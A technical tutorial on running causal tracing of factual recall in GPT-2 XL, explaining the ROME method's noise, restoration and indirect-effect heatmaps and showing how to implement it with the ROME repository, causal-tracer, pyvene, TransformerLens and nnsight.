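# Running causal tracing in software: the ROME repository, TransformerLens, pyvene and nnsight

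## What a causal trace measures and what the software must do

Causal tracing locates which internal states of a language model carry a recalled fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to find where GPT-style models store facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Experimenters add random noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then rerun the damaged prompt many times, each time restoring one undamaged internal state, and record how far the answer recovers. Meng and colleagues wanted to use the resulting map to understand a very opaque kind of network and to find where to repair a model that has a fact wrong.

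The ROME repository, the code for "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", runs causal tracing directly. Three general libraries, TransformerLens, pyvene and nnsight, can run it too, but the user must do more of the work.

### The parts of the model that a trace touches

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Meng and colleagues did most of their tracing on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. It splits the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven tokens, and the software numbers their positions from 0.

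| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | Space | Need | le | is | in | downtown |
| Part of the subject | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

"Needle" is two tokens, so the subject covers positions 0 to 3. GPT-2 attaches the space between two words to the second word, so the expected answer is " Seattle", with a space in front.

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that it learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) draw the transformer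 in the same way, as one stream per token with attention moving information between streams. For position $i$ and layer $l$, with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output, the sum is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding. (The formula counts layers from 1 and the software counts them from 0, so "layer 0" in a program is $l = 1$ here.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing (3rd ed. draft)*, cover the full architecture in their seventh chapter.

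In GPT models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the prediction of the next token comes from the last position alone, after the last layer. Information the model computes about the Space Needle at positions 0 to 3 can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches position 6 through attention, and a causal trace follows that route.

To run a causal trace, the software needs access to vectors that a model normally computes and discards. A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to output probabilities, and a hook is a function that a programmer attaches to part of the model to read or replace that part's output during the pass. All four tools are built on the PyTorch library. According to its manual page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs each time a module has computed its output, and if the hook returns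 a value, that value replaces the output.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a hook changing a model's output. The hook edits a module's input just before the module runs, setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the continuation, so that the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". The weights don't change, and the effect disappears once the programmer removes the hook.

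### Three runs on one prompt

The clean run is a forward pass on the unaltered prompt. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) is a notebook that repeats the Space Needle experiment with pyvene. In its clean run, GPT-2 XL gives " Seattle" a probability of 0.976 and the runner-up, " Bellev" (the start of Bellevue), 0.003. The model plainly has this fact, which tracing requires. During the clean run, the software also saves the internal states it will need later.

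The corrupted run is a forward pass with noise on the subject. Immediately after the embedding step, the software adds a random vector to each of the four subject positions:

$$h_i^{(0)} := h_i^{(0)} + \varepsilon \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

Each component of $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. Its standard deviation, the noise level, is by default three times that of the model's token embeddings, which comes to about 0.135 in Arora's notebook. (Swapping the subject for another of the same token length is an alternative to noise.)

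With the noise in place, the probability of " Seattle" drops to 0.026. " Los" and " San" now lead with 0.033 and 0.032, and Toronto, Chicago and Houston come just behind Seattle. The model still predicts city names because the noise isn't applied to the words "is in downtown", but it no longer strongly favors any one of them. The notebook uses a single fixed draw of noise, and another draw would give a somewhat different probability for " Seattle".

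The 2022 paper adds noise only to the subject's token embeddings. *Week 5*, a Northeastern University course page on the site of Bau's laboratory, describes adding it to all the token embeddings. That is a different experiment, because it would damage the question along with the subject.

The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that a hook replaces the corrupted vector at one chosen site with the vector from the clean run. A site is a layer, a token position and a kind of component. For example, the site might be the residual stream after layer 15 at position 3, the "le" that ends the subject. Layers 0 to 15 run on the noisy input as before. The hook then inserts the clean vector at position 3, and layers 16 to 47 compute normally on it and the vectors at the other positions. Those at positions 0 to 2 are still corrupted, and those at positions 4 to 6 have already picked up some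 of the corruption through attention. If the model predicts " Seattle" again, the restored vector held enough information about the Space Needle to recover the answer.

### From probabilities to a heatmap

Two subtractions turn these runs into measurements. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability in a restored run. The total effect and the indirect effect are then

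$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

For the Space Needle, the total effect is the drop caused by the noise, 0.976 − 0.026 = 0.950, which is roughly the most that a restoration can undo. The indirect effect is the part of that drop undone by restoring a single state. Meng and colleagues took both quantities from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. One could also compute a direct effect, which passes through everything except the chosen state, but they found it noisy and uninformative.

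Each restored run fills one cell of the heatmap. Suppose that restoring layer 15 at position 3 raised the probability of " Seattle" to a made-up value of 0.500. The indirect effect would be 0.500 − 0.026 = 0.474, about half of the total effect, and would set the shade of the cell in column 15 and row 3. With 48 layers and seven positions, the full heatmap takes 336 restored runs. Arora's notebook colours the cells by the probability of " Seattle", without subtracting the 0.026. This shifts the scale but not the pattern, so a reader comparing two heatmaps needs to know which quantity each one plots.

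The architecture alone determines the values of some cells. Restoring the last position after the last layer must return the full 0.976, since the prediction depends on nothing else, and restoring any other position after the last layer must change nothing. In the Space Needle heatmap of Meng and colleagues, the effects are strong at a late site, in the last layers at "downtown", and at an early site, in the middle layers at "le". They found the late site unsurprising, but the early site was a discovery because it lies several tokens before the model has to name the city.

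A dark cell means that restoring the state was sufficient to bring the answer back under this particular corruption. It does not show that the model would fail without that state, because other states may be sufficient too. Neighbouring cells also overlap. The residual stream after layer 16 is the stream after layer 15 plus whatever layer 16 added, so restoring either one puts back much of the same information. The indirect effects in a heatmap therefore do not add up to the total effect.

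Separate heatmaps for the MLP and attention outputs show which kind of component contributed the information. For these, the software normally restores the outputs of several adjacent layers together, called a window, because one MLP output is only one term in a long sum, whereas the residual stream at the same point holds everything added so far. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) follow the original paper in using a window of ten layers, which is cut short near either end of the network.

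One prompt may be unusual, so researchers average over many. For $N$ prompts, the average total effect and the average indirect effect of a site $s$ are

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{TE}_n \qquad\qquad \text{AIE}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{IE}_n(s)$$

Prompts and subjects differ in length, so position 3 in one prompt has no natural counterpart in the next. Averaging across prompts therefore requires positions defined by role, such as "last subject token" or "last token of the prompt". Meng and colleagues averaged across 1,000 facts this way.

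### What any implementation has to do

A causal trace involves the same six tasks in any tool, and the user either writes the code for each one or relies on a library for it.

1. Find the subject's tokens. The user thinks of "The Space Needle" as three words, and the model receives four tokens. A program that gets the range wrong by one leaves part of the name free of noise, or damages a word of the question.
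2. Corrupt those tokens. The noise goes onto the embeddings at the subject's positions, before the first layer runs, and nowhere else.
3. Keep the clean states. A hook copies out the vectors during the clean run. For the residual stream in the Space Needle prompt that means 336 vectors, and the attention and MLP heatmaps need their own.
4. Restore a site. Another hook overwrites the vector at one position with its clean counterpart and leaves the other positions alone. Wu and colleagues call the hooks that save states getters and the hooks that write them setters.
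5. Read the answer's probability. The software takes the model's output at the last position, converts the raw scores into probabilities and looks up the entry for " Seattle", token number 7312 in GPT-2's vocabulary. If the answer were Bellevue, this step would read only the probability of " Bellev", its first piece.
6. Repeat over all sites. Each restored run has to start afresh from the corrupted prompt. If a hook from the previous run is still attached, the model runs with two restored states, and the cell credits one of them with the work of both.

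Copying an internal state from one run into another is a general technique called activation patching, which is not specific to facts. Most of the tools exist to support it in all its forms, and only the ROME repository grew up around the causal tracing experiment. Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, of MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, released *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* in 2022 as the code for their paper. It is named after their method for editing facts, and one of its notebooks performs the trace they used to decide where to edit. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens the same year, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and becoming frustrated with the open-source tools for studying a model's internals. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it. The nnsight repository dates from October 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.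 Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who are mainly at Northeastern and include Bau, built it so that researchers could also experiment on models too large for their own machines, through a shared remote service called NDIF. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, presented pyvene in March 2024 as a library in which users describe an intervention in a configuration that others can load and reuse. Their paper includes a case study that reproduces the Space Needle heatmaps in about 20 lines of code.

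## Running a trace with the original ROME repository

The ROME repository is the quickest way to get a first heatmap for someone who has a suitable GPU and doesn't mind using an older model. According to the README of *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the code requires a GPU and supports two models, GPT-2 XL and EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

### From installation to a first heatmap

The user downloads the repository, installs conda (a package manager that can keep each project's software in a separate environment) and runs one script from the top folder:

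```
./scripts/setup_conda.sh
```

The code for the trace is in `notebooks/causal_trace.ipynb`, which users can modify to trace any statement. Meng and colleagues' project page also links to a causal tracing demo on Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser.

The Space Needle prompt is a good first test because its results are known. On GPT-2 XL, the clean probability of " Seattle" should be close to 0.98, and the corrupted probability should be far lower. The heatmap should have an early site at "le" and a late site at "downtown". If the clean probability is wrong, the problem is in the model or the prompt, and there is no point in looking at the heatmap yet.

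The code is old. The *kmeng01/rome* entry on Ecosyste.ms, with data from October 2024, lists the last change as 20 April 2024 and 23 issues as open. The README still describes EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model as a coming release, although the 2022 paper already includes traces of it. Running the code in a separate environment is safer because newer versions of the underlying libraries may have changed the modules that the hooks attach to.

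### The loop behind each cell

Meng and colleagues repeated the corruption ten times for each prompt, with different noise each time. One cell of the heatmap is then an average over ten restored runs. In outline:

```
clean = internal states from a run on the unaltered prompt
draws = ten samples of noise for the subject's tokens

baseline = average of P(answer) over ten corrupted runs

for each token position i:
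    for each layer l:
        for each draw in draws:
            start a run with this noise on the subject
            after layer l, overwrite position i with clean[l, i]
            finish the run and read P(answer)
        score[i, l] = average of the ten probabilities
        effect[i, l] = score[i, l] - baseline
```

The innermost loop can run as one pass instead of ten. A program can put eleven copies of the prompt into one batch, leave the first row clean and add a different draw of noise to each of the others. The rows move through the layers together without affecting one another, so once layer 15 has run, a hook can copy the clean vector for position 3 from the first row into the other ten before layer 16 starts. The program then doesn't have to store the clean states beforehand, but it recomputes the clean row for every cell.

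With this layout, the average must cover only the ten noised rows. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.976 in the clean row and 0.026 in each noised row. Averaging all eleven gives a baseline of about 0.11. The restored scores contain the same error, so most of it cancels in the subtraction, but every indirect effect is one eleventh too small. The mistake is hard to spot because the heatmap looks normal.

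The program should also convert each run's raw scores into probabilities before averaging, because averaging the raw scores first gives a different number. For example, if a model has only two possible answers and two draws of noise leave the right one with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, the average probability is 0.255. Averaging the raw scores and then converting gives about 0.09.

The noise should also be the same for every cell. Otherwise two neighbouring cells differ partly because their noise differs, and the heatmap becomes speckled. A fixed seed for the random number generator prevents this. Arora sets the seed to 1 in the pyvene notebook and rebuilds the same noise for each restored run. A fixed seed also makes the whole heatmap identical on every rerun, so the user has to change the seed to see how much the result depends on the noise.

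### Windows of ten layers

Meng and colleagues first restored the output of one MLP or one attention component at a time, which generally had negligible effects. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. After layer 17, for example, the residual stream is a sum of 37 terms, and restoring one MLP output corrects only one of them.

They therefore restored ten adjacent layers together and plotted the result at the window's centre. The program overwrites all ten outputs in the same run and records one probability at the end, rather than averaging ten separate effects. Adjacent windows share nine of their ten layers, which makes the MLP and attention heatmaps smooth. A peak at layer 17 is therefore evidence about the window of layers around it, rather than about layer 17 specifically.

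Ten is an even number, so a window has no true middle layer, and the published descriptions differ by one. The paper's appendix gives the range for a centre $l$ as $l-4$ to $l+5$. The formula in Arora's notebook produces $l-5$ to $l+4$:

| Centre | Layers in the paper's appendix | Layers in the pyvene notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 4 |
| 17 | 13 to 22 | 12 to 21 |
| 47 | 43 to 47 | 42 to 47 |

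The difference may have arisen from counting the restored layers from 1 and the centre from 0, which would turn the notebook's range into the paper's. It shifts a heatmap sideways by one layer, which matters only when someone compares exact peak layers between two programs. Printing the list of restored layers for one centre shows which convention a copy of the code follows. The cut at the edges matters more for reading a heatmap, because the first and last columns restore only five or six layers and may look weaker for that reason alone.

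### The published run on 1,000 facts

The averaged heatmaps in the paper come from 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. Meng and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset they built for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and had the model continue each sentence, always choosing the most probable token. They kept a text if the model named the correct answer before any other capitalized word. The prompt was everything before the answer, including words the model had generated. If the model continued "The Space Needle is in" with "the heart of downtown Seattle", the prompt would end at "downtown". If the continuation mentioned the Pacific coast first, the text would be discarded.

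This filter ensures that the answer is the model's top prediction, but its probability can still be low. The correct token's average probability was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. The Space Needle prompt, at nearly 98%, is far from typical, so heatmaps for ordinary facts will probably be much paler.

The paper's appendix gives the answer's probability after restoration, and its main text gives average indirect effects, which should equal those probabilities minus 8.47%. The table compares the two. Its last column shows another statistic from the appendix, calculated by taking the best restoration in each prompt and then averaging across prompts.

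| What the run restored | Where the average peaks | Probability there | Minus 8.47 | Indirect effect in main text | Average of each prompt's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 15.0% | 6.5 | 8.7 | 19.5% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centre 17 | 15.0% | 6.5 | 6.6 | 23.6% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centre 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 | none given | 19.4% |

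The main text and the appendix agree to within rounding on the MLP figures and the total effect (18.6 points in the main text, 18.5 by subtraction), but not on the figures for single states. An indirect effect of 8.7 points would mean a restored probability of about 17.2%, but the appendix gives 15.0%. It also gives 15.0% for the MLP windows, where the figure fits, so one of the two may be a mistake. The discrepancy affects the strength of the headline result, since a single state recovers 47% of the total effect using the main text's figure and 35% using the appendix's. The peak is in the same location in both, and the 95% confidence intervals in the appendix separate the peaks from their surroundings.

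The last column is higher because prompts peak at different layers. If one fact is strongest at layer 13 and another at layer 19, the average at either layer combines a peak with a lower value. The gap is large for MLP windows, 23.6% against 15.0%. In a typical prompt, restoring some window of MLP outputs returns the answer's probability almost to its clean value.

In the main text, Meng and colleagues also report that the effect of attention at the last subject token reaches only 1.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the MLPs. They base their account of recall on this contrast, proposing that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the last position.

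Individual facts do not all follow the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows". The model's prediction of Mitsubishi Electric's location depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on "Madame". In one low-confidence case, no part of the subject was decisive, and the model seems to have predicted "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt. A heatmap for a single fact may therefore be correct even if the early site appears in an unexpected place. Averages grouped by token position, such as "last subject token", hide these cases.

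### Freezing the MLPs

An ordinary trace doesn't show whether a restored state already contains the fact or only allows later layers to look it up. If the program restores the residual stream after layer 5, the MLPs from layer 6 onwards receive a cleaner input and may retrieve the fact themselves. Meng and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities with a variant that prevents the later MLPs from responding to the restored state.

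The program first saves the MLP outputs at the chosen token during the corrupted run. It then performs the restored run as before, but at every later layer $k$ it replaces the MLP output at that token with the saved, corrupted one. In the notation of the residual stream formula, with an asterisk for values from the corrupted run,

$$h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(k-1)} + a_i^{(k)} + m_{i*}^{(k)} \quad \text{for } k > l$$

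The clean state can still influence the answer through attention, but no longer through the MLPs at its own position. The saved outputs and the restored run must use the same draw of noise, because otherwise the program freezes the MLPs at values from a different corruption.

With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. It therefore seems that an early state identifies the subject but does not yet contain the answer, and that the middle MLPs add what is missing. A frozen run artificially mixes clean and corrupted values, which could disturb the model in ways unrelated to facts. Freezing attention creates a similar mixture, but Meng and colleagues found no such transition between lower and higher layers when they tried it, so a general disturbance is a less likely explanation. *Knowledge Tracing*, a simplified reimplementation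 of the method, includes both variants.

### Moving the code to a newer model

Three things in a trace depend on the model, and the names of its modules come first. Hooks attach to modules by name, and the names differ between model families. In the Hugging Face versions of GPT-2 and Llama they are:

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
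| Layer 15 | `transformer.h.15` | `model.layers.15` |
| Its attention | `transformer.h.15.attn` | `model.layers.15.self_attn` |
| Its MLP | `transformer.h.15.mlp` | `model.layers.15.mlp` |

For any other PyTorch model, `model.named_modules()` lists the module names. A wrong name usually stops the program with an error. Mistaking a module's output format is more dangerous. Some modules return their vectors alone, and others return them as the first item of a tuple. Code written for tuples uses `output[0]` to get the vectors. On a plain tensor, `output[0]` selects the first row of the batch, and the hook may then edit the wrong numbers without warning.

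The next setting is the noise level, which is about 0.135 for GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX to match the size of those models' embeddings. Using the GPT-2 XL value for GPT-J would make the noise more than five times as strong as theirs.

The tokenizer also changes which positions belong to the subject. Llama's tokenizer puts a start-of-sequence marker in front of the prompt, which shifts every later token by one position. Code that still corrupts positions 0 to 3 adds noise to the marker and misses the end of the subject's name. A University of Toronto programming assignment has students write a function that searches for the subject's tokens in the prompt and tells them to leave the start marker out of the final table. The code also has to look up the answer's token ID again, since 7312 is the ID for " Seattle" only in GPT-2's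 vocabulary.

A packaged version of the code takes over much of this. The developer of causal-tracer started from ROME's tracing code and added batch processing and automatic calculation of the noise level, according to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *chanind/causal-tracer* (2024). It handles GPT-2 and Llama-based models without further setup, and a short program is enough for an MLP heatmap:

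```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from causal_tracer import CausalTracer, plot_hidden_flow_heatmap

name = "gpt2-xl"
tracer = CausalTracer(
    AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name),
    AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name),
)
flow = tracer.calculate_hidden_flow(
    "The Space Needle is in downtown",
    subject="The Space Needle", kind="mlp", window=10,
)
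plot_hidden_flow_heatmap(flow)
```

By default, the library uses ten noise samples and batches of 32. For an unfamiliar model, the user supplies the module names in a `LayerConfig` object. The library can also restrict the trace to certain layers or to the subject's tokens, which saves time but leaves the rest of the heatmap empty. As of March 2025, it had last been changed in April 2024, the same month as the ROME repository, so it too may need changes to work with a recent model.

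For traces over many prompts, Google's *Does Localization Inform Editing?* repository has a command-line script, `experiments/tracing.py`. It builds on the code for MEMIT, the successor to the ROME editing method. The user sets three folder paths in the file and chooses the model, the dataset, the number of prompts and one or more window sizes when starting the script. The main run used GPT-J, the first 2,000 CounterFact prompts and windows of ten, five, three and one layers. GPT-J completed only 652 of those prompts correctly, and the researchers traced only those. A study should therefore start with several times as many prompts as it needs to trace.

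The Python library graphpatch shares ROME's purpose but works differently. Its developer writes in the LessWrong post *graphpatch* that the idea came from trying to replicate ROME on Llama, which was awkward because reaching some intermediate values meant rewriting the model's code. Ordinary hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules. Graphpatch uses PyTorch's compiler to extract the model's full graph of computations, so users can also patch values inside a module. The documentation for version 0.1.0 links to a demo that replicates ROME. That version requires PyTorch 2 but, unlike the original ROME repository, does not require a GPU.

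## Writing the same trace in pyvene, TransformerLens and nnsight

In all three general libraries, a restored run needs the same two edits: noise on the subject's embeddings, and one clean state put back. In pyvene the user lists these edits in a configuration, in TransformerLens the user attaches functions to named points in the model, and in nnsight the user writes them as ordinary lines of Python. The sketches below each restore the residual stream after layer 15 at position 3 of the Space Needle prompt, and a full heatmap is a loop around any of them. They share this setup:

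```python
import numpy as np
import torch

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
prompt = "The Space Needle is in downtown"
draw = np.random.RandomState(1).randn(1, 4, 1600)
noise = 0.13462981581687927 * torch.from_numpy(draw).float()
```

The noise has one row for each of the four subject tokens, and 1,600 is the length of GPT-2 XL's vectors. The noise is the same draw as in Arora's notebook, so each library should reproduce the notebook's probabilities for " Seattle", which are 0.976 in the clean run and 0.026 in the corrupted run. Anyone who gets other values should fix the discrepancy before making a heatmap. The sketches run on a CPU. On a GPU, the model, tokens and noise must all be on the same device.

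### pyvene

A pyvene configuration lists places in the model and the type of edit to make at each.

```python
import pyvene as pv

class NoiseIntervention(pv.ConstantSourceIntervention,
                        pv.LocalistRepresentationIntervention):
    def __init__(self, embed_dim, **kwargs):
        super().__init__()
        self.interchange_dim = embed_dim

    def forward(self, base, source=None, subspaces=None):
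        return base + noise

_, tokenizer, gpt = pv.create_gpt2(name="gpt2-xl")
tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")

config = pv.IntervenableConfig(
    representations=[
        pv.RepresentationConfig(0, "block_input"),
        pv.RepresentationConfig(15, "block_output"),
    ],
    intervention_types=[NoiseIntervention, pv.VanillaIntervention],
)
_, out = pv.IntervenableModel(config, gpt)(
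    tokens,
    [None, tokens],
    {"sources->base": ([None, [[3]]], [[[0, 1, 2, 3]], [[3]]])},
)
probs = pv.embed_to_distrib(gpt, out.last_hidden_state, logits=False)
print(probs[0, -1, 7312])
```

`NoiseIntervention` is a custom class adapted here from the one in Arora's notebook. It adds noise to the input of layer 0, after GPT-2 has added the position embeddings. Since both steps are additions, the result is the same as adding the noise to the token embeddings.

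`VanillaIntervention` replaces a vector with the corresponding one from another run, and pyvene calls that run the source. Here the source is the same prompt without noise, so pyvene collects the clean state itself. Adding the noise doesn't require another run, so its source is `None`.

The nested lists give token positions. The first half of the pair sets where pyvene reads in the source, and the second sets where it writes in the corrupted run. The two must match for a restoration. If the first half were `[[2]]` and the second `[[3]]`, pyvene would copy the state of "Need" into "le" without reporting an error.

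For the MLP heatmap, the notebook restores `mlp_activation`, the vector inside the MLP just before its last matrix multiplication. Restoring `mlp_output` is equivalent, because the MLP computes its output at a position from that vector alone. The notebook's helper function restores a window of ten layers by default, so the residual stream heatmap needs `window=1`. Without it, each cell shows the effect of restoring up to ten states, and the effects look stronger and more spread out than they should.

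The notebook's noise class always creates one sample from seed 1, whereas the original method averages over ten samples. Putting ten copies of the prompt in a batch doesn't help, because PyTorch applies the same sample to every copy and all ten runs are identical. The user has to change the seed between runs or create a separate sample for each copy. The class also assumes a four-token subject and GPT-2 XL's noise level. A subject of another length causes an error, but an unsuitable noise level does not.

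A separate example in the paper by Wu and colleagues adds noise to the Space Needle prompt, but it does not reproduce the noise used in causal tracing. It calls `torch.rand`, which draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of `torch.randn`, which draws from a normal distribution. It also draws only one vector for all four tokens and doesn't scale it.

| | `torch.rand` example | Causal tracing on GPT-2 XL |
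|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Normal |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.289 | 0.135 |
| Different noise for each token | No | Yes |

The positive mean matters less than it appears to, because GPT-2 applies layer normalization before each attention or MLP module. This subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which removes any constant added to all of them. The remaining noise is about twice as strong as intended and identical for every subject token.

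The code printed in the paper also needs corrections. The noise example defines `noising_config` but passes `config` to the model, and the tracing loop unpacks two values from a function that returns one. The notebook is a better starting point, although it dates from November 2023 and installs whatever version of pyvene is currently on GitHub.

### TransformerLens

In TransformerLens, an intervention is a function attached to a hook point. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a module that passes its input through unchanged until the user attaches a hook.

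TransformerLens version 3.0, announced on 17 April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), changed the recommended way to load a model. Earlier versions used `HookedTransformer`, which rebuilt every model inside the library. The new `TransformerBridge` keeps the Hugging Face implementation and adds hook points around it. `HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

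```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2-xl", device="cpu")
tokens = model.to_tokens(prompt, prepend_bos=False)

site = "blocks.15.hook_out"
_, clean = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=[site])

def add_noise(x, hook):
    x[:, 0:4] += noise
    return x

def restore(x, hook):
    x[:, 3] = clean[hook.name][:, 3]
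    return x

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("embed.hook_out", add_noise), (site, restore)],
)
print(logits[0, -1].softmax(-1)[7312])
```

Because `restore` looks up the clean state by the hook's name, the same function works for a window if the user caches the MLP outputs of ten layers and attaches `restore` to each. The function must overwrite only the chosen position. The short activation patching example in *The Hook System* returns the whole clean tensor, which restores every position. In a causal trace, that would give 0.976 in every cell.

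By default, TransformerLens puts a start token before the prompt, even for models trained without one, so the subject's positions shift by one on GPT-2, as they do on Llama. According to the TransformerLens documentation for the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, this setting causes most off-by-one position errors. The start token also changes the model's input, so the probabilities may not match those in Arora's notebook.

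Passing text with `prepend_bos=False` to both functions can still misalign the two runs. In TransformerLens's version 3 source code, `run_with_hooks` applies this setting when the input is text, but `run_with_cache` converts the text to tokens with the default setting. The clean cache then has eight positions and the corrupted run has seven, so restoring position 3 inserts the clean state of "Need" at "le" without a warning. Converting the prompt to tokens once and passing the same tokens to both functions, as in the sketch, avoids this.

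In the same source code, `run_with_hooks` silently skips any hook name it can't find. A wrong name for the noise hook leaves every cell at the clean probability, and a wrong name for the restoring hook leaves every cell at the corrupted probability. A line such as `assert site in model.hook_dict` catches the mistake.

When `run_with_cache` finishes, it removes the temporary hooks from every point it cached, including hooks that the user attached earlier. This matters for the variant with frozen MLPs, which has to save states from the corrupted run. If the embedding hook is removed, a second call inside the same `model.hooks(...)` block may run without noise. Caching only the states the user needs leaves that hook in place.

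The old name for the site in the sketch is `blocks.15.hook_resid_post`. TransformerLens's documentation is inconsistent about old names: according to the migration guide, they work immediately on a bridge, but according to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they work only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. New code can use the new names to avoid the problem.

The new name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` needs checking because TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists it twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. An attention heatmap needs the attention output, which is a different vector from the residual stream. If the hook does return the attention output in GPT-2, the vectors at `hook_in`, `attn.hook_out` and `mlp.hook_out` should add up to the one at the block's `hook_out`.

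**Weight processing.** `HookedTransformer` modifies a model's weights on loading to make them easier to interpret. `TransformerBridge` leaves them alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. One of the modifications, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, including the token embeddings. GPT-2's predictions stay the same because layer normalization removes that mean anyway. The standard deviation of the embeddings can change, though. If $\mu_t$ is the average component of token $t$'s embedding, then

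$$\sigma_{\text{raw}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{centered}}^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(\mu_t)$$

Centering can therefore only lower the standard deviation, and a program that sets the noise to three times that value adds slightly or substantially less noise, depending on the model. Calculating the noise level from the raw weights avoids this. The user can't undo the processing without reloading the model, and shouldn't call the function twice.

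TransformerLens also has functions, such as `get_act_patch_mlp_out`, that produce a heatmap in one call. They take the tokens of a corrupted prompt and attach one restoring hook per pass (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py*, 2025). This suits token replacement, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". For noise, the user would pass the original tokens and make the call inside a `model.hooks(...)` block that keeps a noise hook on the embedding during every pass.

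The results would still differ from the original heatmaps. The functions restore one layer at a time, rather than the windows of layers used in the original MLP and attention heatmaps. The residual stream function `get_act_patch_resid_pre` restores each layer's input instead of its output, which shifts the heatmap one column to the right. The code also predates version 3.0 and was written for `HookedTransformer`. A loop around the sketch above avoids these problems.

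Small numerical differences are normal. TransformerLens uses a version of attention that lets hooks read its intermediate values, and its results can differ by about 0.001 from those of a model loaded with Hugging Face's default attention.

### nnsight

In nnsight, the user opens a trace block and writes the edits as if the model's internal values were already available. The library then carries them out during the forward pass. This sketch follows the interface of version 0.8.4, from November 2026:

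```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2-xl", dispatch=True)

with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(prompt):                       # clean run
        state = model.transformer.h[15].output[:, 3].save()
        clean = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
    with tracer.invoke(prompt):                       # corrupted run
        model.transformer.wte.output[:, 0:4] += noise
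        corrupted = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()

with model.trace(prompt):                             # restored run
    model.transformer.wte.output[:, 0:4] += noise
    model.transformer.h[15].output[:, 3] = state
    restored = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()

for logits in (clean, corrupted, restored):
    print(logits.softmax(-1)[7312])
```

Each `invoke` adds a prompt to the batch, and the code inside it acts only on that prompt's rows. The clean and corrupted runs therefore share one forward pass, but only the second prompt gets the noise. Within an `invoke`, the lines must follow the order in which the model computes the values. The noise line has to come before the line for layer 15, because the model has already used the embeddings by then.

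Values that the user needs after the block require `.save()`. The sketch saves the clean state and inserts it in a second trace, so it doesn't depend on the timing of the two invokes. To do everything in one pass, the user can put both copies of the prompt in a single batch, much as in the ROME code:

```python
with model.trace([prompt, prompt]):
    model.transformer.wte.output[1, 0:4] += noise[0]
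    h = model.transformer.h[15].output
    h[1, 3] = h[0, 3]
    logits = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()
```

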